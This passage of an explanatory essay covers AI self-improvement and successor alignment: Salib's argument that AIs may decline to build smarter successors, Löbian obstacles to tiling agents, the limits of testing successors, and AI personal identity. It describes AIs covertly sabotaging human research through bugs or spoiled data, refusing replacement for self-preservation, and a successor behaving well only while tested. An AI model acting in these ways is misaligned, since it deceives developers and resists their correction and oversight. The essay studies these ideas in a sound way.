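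The threshold depends on how much AI1 values the extra metal. If the value grows only with the square root of the tonnage, declining is worth 10 and success about 31.6, so *p* must be above about 32%. The threshold also depends on what happens if AI1 declines. Suppose its developers will replace it next month, and it can bend only 5 tonnes before then. If it values every tonne equally, a 0.5% chance of success is enough.

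Salib also notes that people are likely to stop running obsolete models once they have better ones, and he treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research. But an AI that couldn't stop the research might do better to help build its replacement, since it would have some chance of passing on its goals. AI1's decision therefore depends on what it would lose by waiting, as well as on how likely it is to fail at aligning its successor.

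### Six orders of emergence

Whether an AI declines also depends on its capabilities. Salib distinguishes three: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. Ignoring ties, these can emerge in six orders. The table gives his ratings of the danger to humans in each order and of how dangerous the world would be if that order were likely.

| Order | Capabilities as they emerge | What the AI does | Danger | Danger if the order were likely |
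|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2 | Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | Improves at once, as far as possible | High | Low |
| 3 | Seeing the risk, improving, aligning | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low | Low |
| 4 | Seeing the risk, aligning, improving | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low | Low |
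| 5 | Aligning, seeing the risk, improving | Improves as far as possible once it can | High | Low |
| 6 | Aligning, improving, seeing the risk | Improves as far as possible once it can | High | Low |

The last column looks odd, because orders 2, 5 and 6 go from high to low. Orders 4, 5 and 6 would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would presumably then solve alignment soon and could make AIs safe. Orders 2, 5 and 6 would be likely only if alignment were easier than seeing the risk, in which case alignment would tend to happen without anyone trying. AIs might then adopt the goals of whoever built them, though Salib can't think of a mechanism for this. That would be bad if the builder were an unaligned AI. Or AIs might all arrive at the same moral principles, which could match human values.

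This reasoning treats alignment as one problem, equally hard for everyone. An AI with a simple goal might find it easy to pass that goal on, while people still didn't know how to give an AI their own goals. Order 5 or 6 could then be likely for that AI without being good for humans. I don't think Salib's symmetry between the two problems rules this out.

In order 1, the AI improves for a while before it sees the danger, then stops until it has solved alignment. In a line of successors, the AI that stops may not be the one that started. Suppose A values bending and builds B, which values casting. B builds C, which values stamping paper clips out of sheet metal, and C is the first to see the risk. C stops to protect stamping, but A's goal was already lost when A built B.

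The danger of order 1 depends on how long the AI takes to see the risk. With the steady 10% gains in the earlier toy calculation, a line that stops after fifty generations reaches about 117 times its starting level, compared with 1.6 times after five. An AI that pauses at a higher level may also solve alignment sooner and start again. Salib expects the pause to come early, at about the human level, because essentially all humans can understand the risk. This follows only if AIs acquire abilities in roughly the order people do. In the forum version, Salib also considers a narrow system that is superb at improving AI but, like a chess engine, has no awareness of itself or its goals. He thinks such a system would be extremely dangerous, but doesn't count its work as "self"-improvement, because people would be in charge of it.

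He thinks order 3 is by far the most likely. If AI progresses fairly smoothly, easier capabilities should come before harder ones, and he argues that each of the three capabilities includes the one before it. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do advanced machine learning research. To solve alignment, it must find a way to build a system that is both more capable and aligned, and it would probably find many ways to build unaligned systems first.

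People seem to fit this pattern. Most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib adds that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he first posted the paper, could explain the risk and apply it to AIs that build AIs, but didn't yet seem very good at machine learning research.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI able to improve itself would also see the risk in doing so. A program could try thousands of random changes to its code and keep those that raised its score on a test, without recognizing that it had goals. Salib calls such improvement a fluke and expects it to be less reliable than directed research. But a system with enough computing power could tolerate many failed attempts.

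An AI could also see the risk to its goals and build the successor anyway, just as someone may have children knowing that it will change their priorities. The AI might care little about what its successors value, perhaps because its goal is only to finish today's task. Orders 1 and 3 both assume that an AI that sees the risk will act to protect its goals.

### The predicted plateau and the models of 2025 and 2026

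Salib uses order 3 to predict that progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way", when AIs reach roughly human level, meaning that they can do every cognitive task as well as an average human. Such an AI could see the risk but would find alignment about as hard as people do, so it would wait. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. Salib was more cautious in a podcast interview, Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja (2024), *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, where he said that an AI only a little smarter than humans might solve alignment faster than they do.

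Current models are a partial test of the prediction. They are much better at research than GPT-4, and alignment remains unsolved, so by Salib's reasoning they may be entering the stage of order 3 at which an AI should decline to build a smarter successor. Yet they help build later models when told to. Claude couldn't do so much of Anthropic's coding and research if it generally refused.

This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which was about AIs that pursue their own goals and have a say in what happens. Claude mostly works towards goals that people choose. A model asked to speed up a training program may treat that as a programming task, not as a decision about its own replacement. It may also have no lasting goal that a successor could threaten. Explaining a risk when asked, as GPT-4 could, is very different from turning down work because of it.

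But these excuses make the prediction less useful. A plateau requires AIs that see the risk, care about it and can hold back the work, and developers have strong reasons to prevent that combination. In his interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Salib himself said that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that can improve AI. A company whose model refused could retrain it, use another model, or have people do the work again. Companies will also tend to keep the models that help and drop those that don't, whatever most possible AIs would prefer.

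An unwilling AI might not refuse openly. Salib suggests that AIs could slow down human research by adding bugs, spoiling data or producing results that lead nowhere, perhaps working together. The share of code that Claude writes is therefore good evidence against widespread refusal, but much weaker evidence that Claude is doing its best. Testing this would require comparing its work on successors with its work on equally hard but unrelated problems.

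## Can an AI establish that its successor will keep its aims?

An AI that held back for Salib's reason could go ahead once it knew its successor would share its aims. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav use the title phrase for the problem of building such a successor.

An AI can't check a smarter successor's aims by working out everything the successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that a builder able to predict all of the successor's actions would already be as smart as the successor. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had the same difficulty writing characters smarter than himself.

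People can form sound expectations about systems smarter than they are. A chess player can't predict every move of a stronger program, but can predict that the program will win. The player might base this on the program's design, since it searches for moves that lead to winning positions, or on its record in earlier games. An AI likewise has two ways to judge a smarter successor. It can try to prove something about how the successor chooses its actions, or it can test the successor and generalise from the results.

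### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took the first way in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a list of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and the utility it should maximise. A second program, the proof searcher, uses the axioms to look for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

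This condition is demanding because the machine must compare a rewrite with further search. Suppose it gains 10 units of utility a day, has 100 days left, and loses 5 units with each rewrite. A rewrite that raises its gain to 11 a day would bring in 1,095 units instead of 1,000. But suppose the axioms also imply that the searcher will find a rewrite tomorrow that raises the gain to 13 a day. The machine should then skip the first rewrite, because waiting for the second yields 1,292 units, while making both yields 1,288.

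The machine evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function, so it would adopt a different goal only if doing so served its present one. This makes the design attractive as a way of preserving aims.

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. The axioms may be too weak to prove that a beneficial change is beneficial, or the proof may be too long to find in time. Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly sort all possible changes into improvements and non-improvements. Schmidhuber's theorem also takes the axioms and the utility function as given. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, a valid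 proof could lead the machine to make a disastrous rewrite.

Later programs that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluate changes by measured results instead of proofs. Schmidhuber's design also has a problem that faster hardware wouldn't solve. One of the most useful rewrites would be a better proof searcher, which would then make further rewrites. To prove that installing it is worthwhile, the machine needs some basis for relying on the new searcher's future proofs.

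### Why a builder can't vouch for its own theory

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ when T proves the sentence φ, and □φ for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that T proves φ. One might expect T to prove □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, unless T is inconsistent:

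If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods guarantee that T proves ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now assume T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

1. If T proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
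2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T can check that proof too, so T ⊢ □ψ. With step 2, this gives T ⊢ φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AIs that build AIs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it will approve successors with the same general design and the same goal, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

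Let G be the sentence that the goal is achieved. Suppose A takes an action b only if T ⊢ (b → G), which means that T proves the action will achieve the goal. A now considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same theory and goal. Since A can't predict which action B will take, it knows only that B will have a proof, so □(b → G) will be true for whichever b it turns out to be. To conclude that B will achieve the goal, A needs

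□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T already proves b → G. So A can vouch only for the actions that it could have justified one at a time, and a smarter successor is useful precisely because A can't go through its actions like that.

Adding the missing principle as an axiom doesn't help. If A adds "whatever T proves is true" to T, it gets a stronger theory that can prove T's theorems are true but can't prove the same of its own. If A instead uses a theory that does prove its own theorems are true, then by Löb's theorem that theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. It therefore proves that every action achieves the goal, so A's rule permits any action.

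T can still be reliable. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic although it can't prove its own consistency. Engineers routinely prove that particular programs have certain properties, and A can do the same for a program whose behaviour it can analyse directly. The problem arises only when the new program will act on proofs that A hasn't seen.

### Three generations with weaker and weaker theories

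An AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be a basic theory of arithmetic. T₁ consists of T₀ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, with axioms about what T₁ proves.

| AI | Acts on proofs in | Can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| B | T₁ | T₀ |
| C | T₀ | Neither T₁ nor T₀ |

A can prove that whatever B proves is true, so it can approve B. A's proof also covers B's later decision to build C, because B will base that decision on a proof in T₁. C can build a thermostat, because it can check each of the thermostat's few actions individually. But if T₀ is the weakest theory in which an AI can do its work, C can't approve another AI like itself, so the chain ends.

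A longer chain of successors only needs to start at a higher level. The line of 49 successors in the earlier toy calculation could begin at T₄₉, whose axioms people could write down mechanically. For a company that trains a new model a few times a year, the limit would hardly matter. A program that rewrote itself 1,000 times a day, and had to justify each new version this way, would use up the same 49 levels in a little over an hour. The limit is therefore much more serious for a system that constantly modifies itself than for a series of separately built machines.

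Each successor would also have a weaker mathematical theory than its builder, however much faster it thought. B can't prove that T₁ is consistent, although A can. This weakening is the main reason to look for a better approach.

### What the proposed solutions give up

The 2013 paper includes a construction called parametric polymorphism, due to Fallenstein. It adds a symbol κ to the theory, which stands for some whole number that the theory never specifies. If the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that it also holds for κ − 1. Suppose B uses the same theory as A and proves that its plan will avoid disaster for κ steps. A may then infer that B will avoid disaster for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step in which A builds B brings the total back to κ, so A can approve B even though B's theory is as strong as its own.

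This works well for goals that divide into steps, such as never causing an explosion. It works less well for a goal that an AI must achieve at some unspecified time, because an AI can avoid failure for κ steps and still never succeed. Fallenstein also described an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. This allows the line of successors to continue indefinitely, but every successor is still mathematically weaker than its builder.

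Some attempts to restore full self-trust let an agent put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent, A, that has to press a button at some point, but leaves the job to its successor, B, whenever it can prove that the button will still get pressed. A reasons that B will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. If A may trust B's proofs completely, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. B reasons in the same way about its own successor, C, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

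Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, showed that a system can assign probabilities P to sentences about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

A system that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is then certain that its own probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. This tiny imprecision is enough to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. A much larger drawback in practice is that no computer could calculate these probabilities.

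In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues came closer to something a computer could run. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a conjecture, given that its later self will assign it more than 90%, is at least about 90%. The inductor can therefore rely on its later self without working out that self's calculations in advance, as Vingean reflection requires.

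But the guarantee holds only in the limit. There is no useful bound on how long the inductor must run first, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm. A successor with a new design might have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue different aims.

### Tiling results since 2025

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs. In their definition, one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

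Many ordinary decision procedures fail this test, as the thought experiment *counterfactual mugging* shows. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, doesn't need the rewrite, because it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

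For one version of this theory, Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that no self-modifying action, m, is expected to do better than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified:

E(utility | m) ≤ max E(utility | a), over all a that don't modify the agent.

The agent needs to know only that it will follow the same decision procedure later, not what it will do. The proof avoids Löb's theorem, which doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but it needs several strong assumptions, including that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and that the agent avoids traps in which its separate choices fail to coordinate. Suppose it chooses a button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red now, and it would profit from rewriting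 itself to choose green.

Demski and colleagues single out one assumption as rather strong, namely that the agent knows or overestimates how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

The theorem leaves out the main reason for building a smarter successor. In the model, the agent already finds the action with the highest expected utility, so it would gain nothing from thinking better. The theorem addresses whether an agent has a motive to tamper with itself, but it doesn't give the agent a way to inspect a newly trained, more capable machine.

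*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes the assumption about future choices. If the agent misjudges the value of those choices by at most ε, it can overrate self-modification by at most ε. Under further conditions, learning makes the average error shrink towards zero. But the average can approach zero even if errors never stop, for example if the agent makes one serious mistake in round 10, another in round 100, another in round 1,000 and so on. A single bad modification might be irreversible. Demski and colleagues raise the related difficulty that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

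Some researchers still pursue the proof-based approach. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe, shows that the program can't prove itself safe, and restores its self-trust with a small change to the acceptance rule. However, one participant in the discussion of Demski's post *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious.

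Another participant in *seeking collaborators* preferred to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the rest becomes very capable. If this part approves successors, it never has to approve a replacement for itself. This seems the most practical of the proposals, but it limits the recursion because the AI can't improve the fixed part. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the alternative, in which a revised mechanism selects later successors and any guarantee about the old mechanism needs checking again. How to do this over many revisions of systems based on language models remains an open question.

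### What tests of a successor can show

No one can yet prove that a neural network has a particular aim. A proof would require a precise definition of what it means for a set of weights to pursue a goal, and a way to show that a network with billions of weights meets that definition. For now, anyone who builds a successor has to rely mainly on tests.

Tests are good at revealing bad successors. If B seizes A's computers in even one realistic trial, A has learned something important. The builder can also start B from the same saved state thousands of times and control everything it sees, which nobody can do with a human recruit. A passed test is harder to interpret. If B behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, A can be 95% confident that B misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1% of such situations. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million similar decisions.

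Lu gives a small example of what a partial test can miss. A program should return an item from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. One faulty repair handles positions that are too high but not those below zero, so it passes tests at 0, 2, 3 and 4 but returns the wrong answer at −1. Checking all eight permitted positions exposes the fault, and here such an exhaustive check is as good as a proof. A general-purpose AI could face far too many situations to check them all.

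Lu also works out when a sample can justify preferring a successor. Suppose each fresh test scores +1 if the new system does better than the old one and −1 if it does worse. With 16 tests and a permitted error of 5%, Lu's rule accepts the successor only if it wins at least 13. A successor that was no better than the old system would pass about 1% of the time.

That figure covers one candidate, but a developer may try many. If each of 20 bad candidates has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer could limit each bad candidate's chance of passing to 0.25%. The risk is higher still if the developer reuses a test. Lu imagines a hidden test containing one of N possible tasks, and N candidates that can each do a different task. Each candidate is unlikely to pass, but a developer who tries them all will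 find one that does. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because each rejection rules out one possible task.

More data also won't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. In another of Lu's examples, the successor scores +1 on every test and −1 in use, so extra tests only strengthen the false conclusion. Lu's rule therefore requires the average score to exceed an allowance for the largest plausible gap between testing and use. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the gap can be at most 2, but no successor could pass with an allowance that large. A smaller allowance needs some justification from outside the tests.

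This problem is severe when the successor is more capable than its builder, because a successor with different aims might recognise a test and behave as the builder wants until it is in use. The more capable the successor, the less reason the builder has to assume that the gap between its behaviour in tests and in use is small. Lu's examples are artificial and involve no neural networks, so they don't show how large the gap is for real systems. Examining the successor's internal workings might justify a smaller allowance for the gap, but only if the builder could interpret what it found.

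A test also requires a definite aim. Lu considers a person who privately chooses 0 or 1 and wants the AI to give the same answer. If the AI has no information about the choice, no checker can accept an answer and guarantee that it matches whichever number the person chose. The person could solve this by revealing the choice once, without supervising every later decision. But an AI that can't read its own learned goal from its weights may be unable to tell a checker what its successor should value.

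If A builds B and B builds C, even a perfect test of B would not show what C will be like. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same starting system, the same first round of tests and the same first successor. In one case, a later modification can produce a further improvement. In the other, no later modification changes the expected reward on any task. The first round of tests can't distinguish the two cases, because the theory places almost no restrictions on what later modifications do. The result is about ability, but the same reasoning applies to aims. A would therefore have to restrict how B may build C, or arrange for someone to test C as well.

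Testing each generation and correcting its mistakes may not be enough, because self-modification can make correction less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent keeps expanding the range of patterns it can represent, a finite set of corrections may no longer generalise. Suppose people correct a successor in 1,000 situations. A system with limited capacity may have to learn a general rule to fit them all, whereas one with far more capacity could memorise 1,000 exceptions and behave as before in the next situation.

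## Is the successor the same AI?

Suppose an AI called A works out better weights and a better scaffold for itself. It could overwrite itself with the new version, B, on the same machine. Or it could load B onto another machine, after which its operators switch A off. B has the same abilities, memories and goals in both cases, and no test of its behaviour could reveal which had happened. Yet many people would say that A survived in the first case but not in the second.

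The operators have little reason to care whether B is the same AI as A, as long as B works. A court might care if it had to decide whether B should be held responsible for something A did, and so might anyone who thinks A has interests of its own. A might care too. If A wanted to go on existing, and editing would preserve it but replacement would destroy it, A would edit itself but refuse to build a replacement.

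Even a successor exactly like the original might not be the same AI. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from the 2010 paper that contains his argument about AI++, describes a twin who matches Chalmers molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities but isn't him, and if someone kills Chalmers, he doesn't survive just because the twin does. Philosophers call this a question of *numerical* identity, meaning whether A and B are one thing or two.

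### Accounts of identity over time

We usually judge whether a physical object is the same one by its physical continuity. A bicycle remains the same bicycle when its owner replaces the tyres, but an identical one from the same factory is a different bicycle. The equivalent for people is a biological account, on which a person survives only if the brain or the organism does.

On a physical account, A survives editing but not replacement. But this distinction is unreliable for software. Solid-state drives normally write changed data to a new location and erase the old data later, so when an AI overwrites its file of weights, the drive in effect writes a new file and then erases the old one. Operators can also move a program to another processor without its users noticing. If A's survival depended on such details, it would be hard to see why anyone should care whether A survived.

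The British philosopher Derek Parfit preferred a psychological account. Two stages of a life are *connected* if direct links join them, as when someone remembers last year's holiday or carries out a plan made then. They are *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define Parfit's *relation R* as connectedness and continuity "with the right kind of cause".

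Continuity can last longer than connectedness. Suppose each generation of an AI passes on 90% of its memories, habits and preferences, and loses a random 10%. Each generation is then strongly connected to the next, so the line stays continuous. But less than half of the original remains after seven generations, and only about 0.5% after fifty.

The requirement about causes excludes mere resemblance. Two successive models from one company may be equally polite because the same staff trained both towards the same description of a good assistant. The newer model's politeness then doesn't come from the older one. But a model that learns from its predecessor's answers inherits something from it. Parfit would probably have accepted this as the right kind of cause, since he came to think that any cause would do.

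A 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, found that 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

Other philosophers start from what a person does. Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that people need to be unified in order to act. Someone with conflicting wishes has only one body, so they have to settle on one course of action, and most actions worth taking last longer than a moment. A person therefore has to treat whoever will finish an action as the same agent who starts it. Applied to AI, this view implies that B is the same AI as A if B takes over A's plans and commitments as its own.

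Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), argued that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a story, which has to fit the facts. On this view, B is A if B's life story includes A's history and is accurate. A newly trained model that had read A's records could fluently describe A's history as its own. But whether "I made those paper clips" is accurate seems to depend on whether B is A, so this view can't settle the question without drawing on the other accounts.

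*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) relates Korsgaard's view to a model that identifies with its goal, and Schechtman's to one that identifies with its stable preferences. The comparison is useful but loose, because many systems can pursue one goal, whereas Korsgaard's argument begins with a single body that can do only one thing at a time. Two successors on separate machines can act independently, so by her reasoning they seem to be two agents even if their goals match.

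| Account | A edits itself into B | Developers train a new model, B | A copy, B, replaces A | B1 and B2 merge into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Same AI, if the hardware persists | New AI | New AI | C is at most one of them |
| Psychological | Same AI, if enough carries over | New AI, unless it inherits A's memories and character | Same AI, if there is only one copy | C partly continues each |
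| Agency | Same AI, if B continues A's plans | New AI, unless it takes over A's plans | Same AI, if it alone continues A's plans | New agent, unless one side's plans prevail |
| Narrative | Same AI, if A's past fits B's story | New AI, unless A's past truly belongs to its story | Same AI, if it alone continues A's story | C has two pasts to reconcile |

If B1 and B2 were two AIs before developers merged them into C, C can't be identical to both. One way to merge two networks with the same layout is to average their weights, and C may then keep some of what each had learned. On a psychological account of identity, B1 and B2 would then each partly survive. Partial survival might matter little to B1 if it valued bending metal and C valued casting it.

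### One AI with two equally good successors

Parfit's division argument concerns a person whose brain surgeons split in two, putting each half into a different body. People have survived the destruction of half their brains, as a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare points out, so it is plausible that the person would survive if only one half went into a new body. Adapted to AI, with A switched off in every case, the handout's argument goes roughly like this:

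1. If the operators start one copy, B1, A continues as B1.
2. If they start only B2 instead, on a different machine, A continues as B2.
3. If they start both, the only difference is that there is another copy.
4. Another copy somewhere else can't turn a continuation into an ending.
5. So if they start both, A continues.

When A divides into B1 and B2, it is hard to say which of them, if either, A continues as. B1 and B2 are two AIs, because they soon have different memories and the operators can delete one and keep the other. A can't be both, because identity is *transitive* and B1 and B2 would then be the same AI. A also can't be just one of them, because nothing makes either a better continuation of A than the other. The remaining possibility is that A is identical to neither and stopped existing when it divided.

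Parfit accepted this but denied that it was anything like death. If B2 had never run, B1 would have been a good continuation of A. B1 has everything it would have had in that case, so B2's existence doesn't make it a worse continuation. A's relation to both B1 and B2 therefore contains whatever matters in survival, even though A is identical to neither. Parfit concluded that relation R matters and identity doesn't. In *Personal identity*, Parfit (1971) had already denied that the question "would it still be me?" must always have a definite answer and great importance.

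In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit drew the same conclusion about a man who is about to die of a heart attack while a replica of him lives on for another forty years. Parfit held that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", though the man's prospects may seem almost as bad as ordinary death. An AI that runs for a day beside its replacement before the operators switch it off is in a similar position. What the AI learned that day is lost unless someone passes it on to the replacement.

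One could reject step 4 and say that A survives as its closest continuer. A would then survive if B1 ran alone, but not if B1 and B2 were equally close. Psychological accounts of identity need a restriction like this, and *The indeterminacy of identity* (Parfit 1993) discusses a clause that excludes branching. Oddly, whether A still exists could then depend on whether a technician in another data centre has started a second copy. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

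Even if identity doesn't matter to survival, operators still need rules about permissions. Suppose A could spend $1,000 a day and approve changes to a database. If its successors B1 and B2 both inherit these permissions, the combined spending limit doubles and the two systems may approve conflicting changes. Asking which of them is really A won't solve this, so the operators have to divide the permissions or choose one successor to receive them.

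In a chain, A, B and C could be three stages of one AI if enough carries over. In a branching tree, A might have two successors, B1 and B2. On most accounts they cannot both be the same AI as A, because they are different from each other. An archive can turn a chain into a tree at any time. If someone restarts last year's A while C is running, the restarted A and C both continue last year's A.

### Lewis's reply

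The American philosopher David Lewis agreed with common sense that identity matters, and tried to reconcile this with the importance of relation R. He treated a person as a whole made up of stages over time, joined by relation R. Two people can share some of their stages, much as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On this view, if A divides into B1 and B2, there were two AIs all along. One consists of A's stages followed by B1's, the other of A's stages followed by B2's, and both survive the division.

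On this view, we can coherently call the systems along any one path through a tree "the same AI throughout". But it requires an odd way of counting. If every system has two successors, there are eight systems after three rounds, and the first system was eight overlapping AIs. The number of AIs a company has today would depend on how many copies it makes next year. Lewis answered that in everyday counting we can treat people who share their present stage as one.

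Lewis's account faces a further problem if the operators delete B1 a day after the division and run B2 for ten years. On this account, the AI that includes B1 lasts only one day after the division, but its stages before the division stood in relation R to all ten years of B2. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, argued that a person's survival can thus lie in someone else's future. Relation R can also hold to a degree and between one stage and many, whereas identity is all-or-nothing and one to one. Because the two can't always coincide, Lewis can't hold that both are what matters.

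Parfit considered the case of Methuselah more important than division. Lewis had imagined Methuselah living for 969 years while new memories and character traits gradually replaced his earlier ones, until almost nothing connected the old man with the young one. The last AI in a long line could likewise have almost no connection to the first, even if the line never branched.

In the line where each generation passes on 90%, the number of AIs depends on what makes two systems the same AI. If the later system must keep at least half of what the earlier one had, no AI spans more than seven consecutive systems, and a line of fifty contains 44 overlapping AIs. If an unbroken chain is enough, the same fifty systems are one AI. Nothing about the systems themselves seems to favour either count. Calling an unbranched line "the same AI throughout" may therefore tell us very little, since the last system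 could have none of the first one's aims.

### Gradual and abrupt replacement

Slow self-editing may be no better than abrupt replacement at preserving an AI's identity. Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If he survives each one, then by transitivity he survives all 100 and ends up with an entirely artificial brain. The doctors could do the same work over hours, minutes or seconds. It isn't obvious why doing it all at once should be fatal, so abrupt replacement seems to preserve Dave too.

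Another case seems to show, on the contrary, that abrupt replacement does not preserve Dave. A scanner copies Dave into a computer and leaves his brain intact, so that there are two beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, and to keep Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave would hardly turn DigiDave into Dave.

These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks a believer in survival should treat the scan as a case of division, while an opponent should say the intermediate stages of gradual replacement are essential. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers's instincts favour survival in both cases, though he is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement.

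The argument for gradual replacement doesn't transfer easily to self-improvement. Dave's new circuits work exactly like the old tissue, so his memories and character never change, whereas an AI improves itself in order to work differently. Chalmers briefly considers enhancement that ends in a wholly different cognitive architecture. He thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives if the changes come one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. But as in the Methuselah case, a long enough series of such changes can produce a mind with almost nothing in common with the original.

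A small edit to a neural network can also cause a large change in its character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave violent and anti-human answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Beckmann and Butlin think the training moved the model towards an "evil" character its weights could already produce. An AI that wanted to change gradually would have to measure the change in its behaviour, not the number of weights it had edited.

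### What a language model's "I" could refer to

So far A has been a single thing that either continues or doesn't. But the same language model weights may be running on many machines, in a million conversations at once. When thousands of these running copies help train the next model, it isn't clear which thing is the A that built B.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities "bound to conversation-based memory threads". As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his argument, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, since one conversation can move from New York to Texas to California while a single chip handles many conversations. A *virtual instance*, the model as it runs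 in one conversation wherever the computing happens, avoids these problems. But a service may switch models halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares an individual defined by its conversation thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists although no single machine contains it. On the thread view, a successor with completely different weights can continue the same individual if it inherits the conversation, but it would be a new individual if it started a fresh one.

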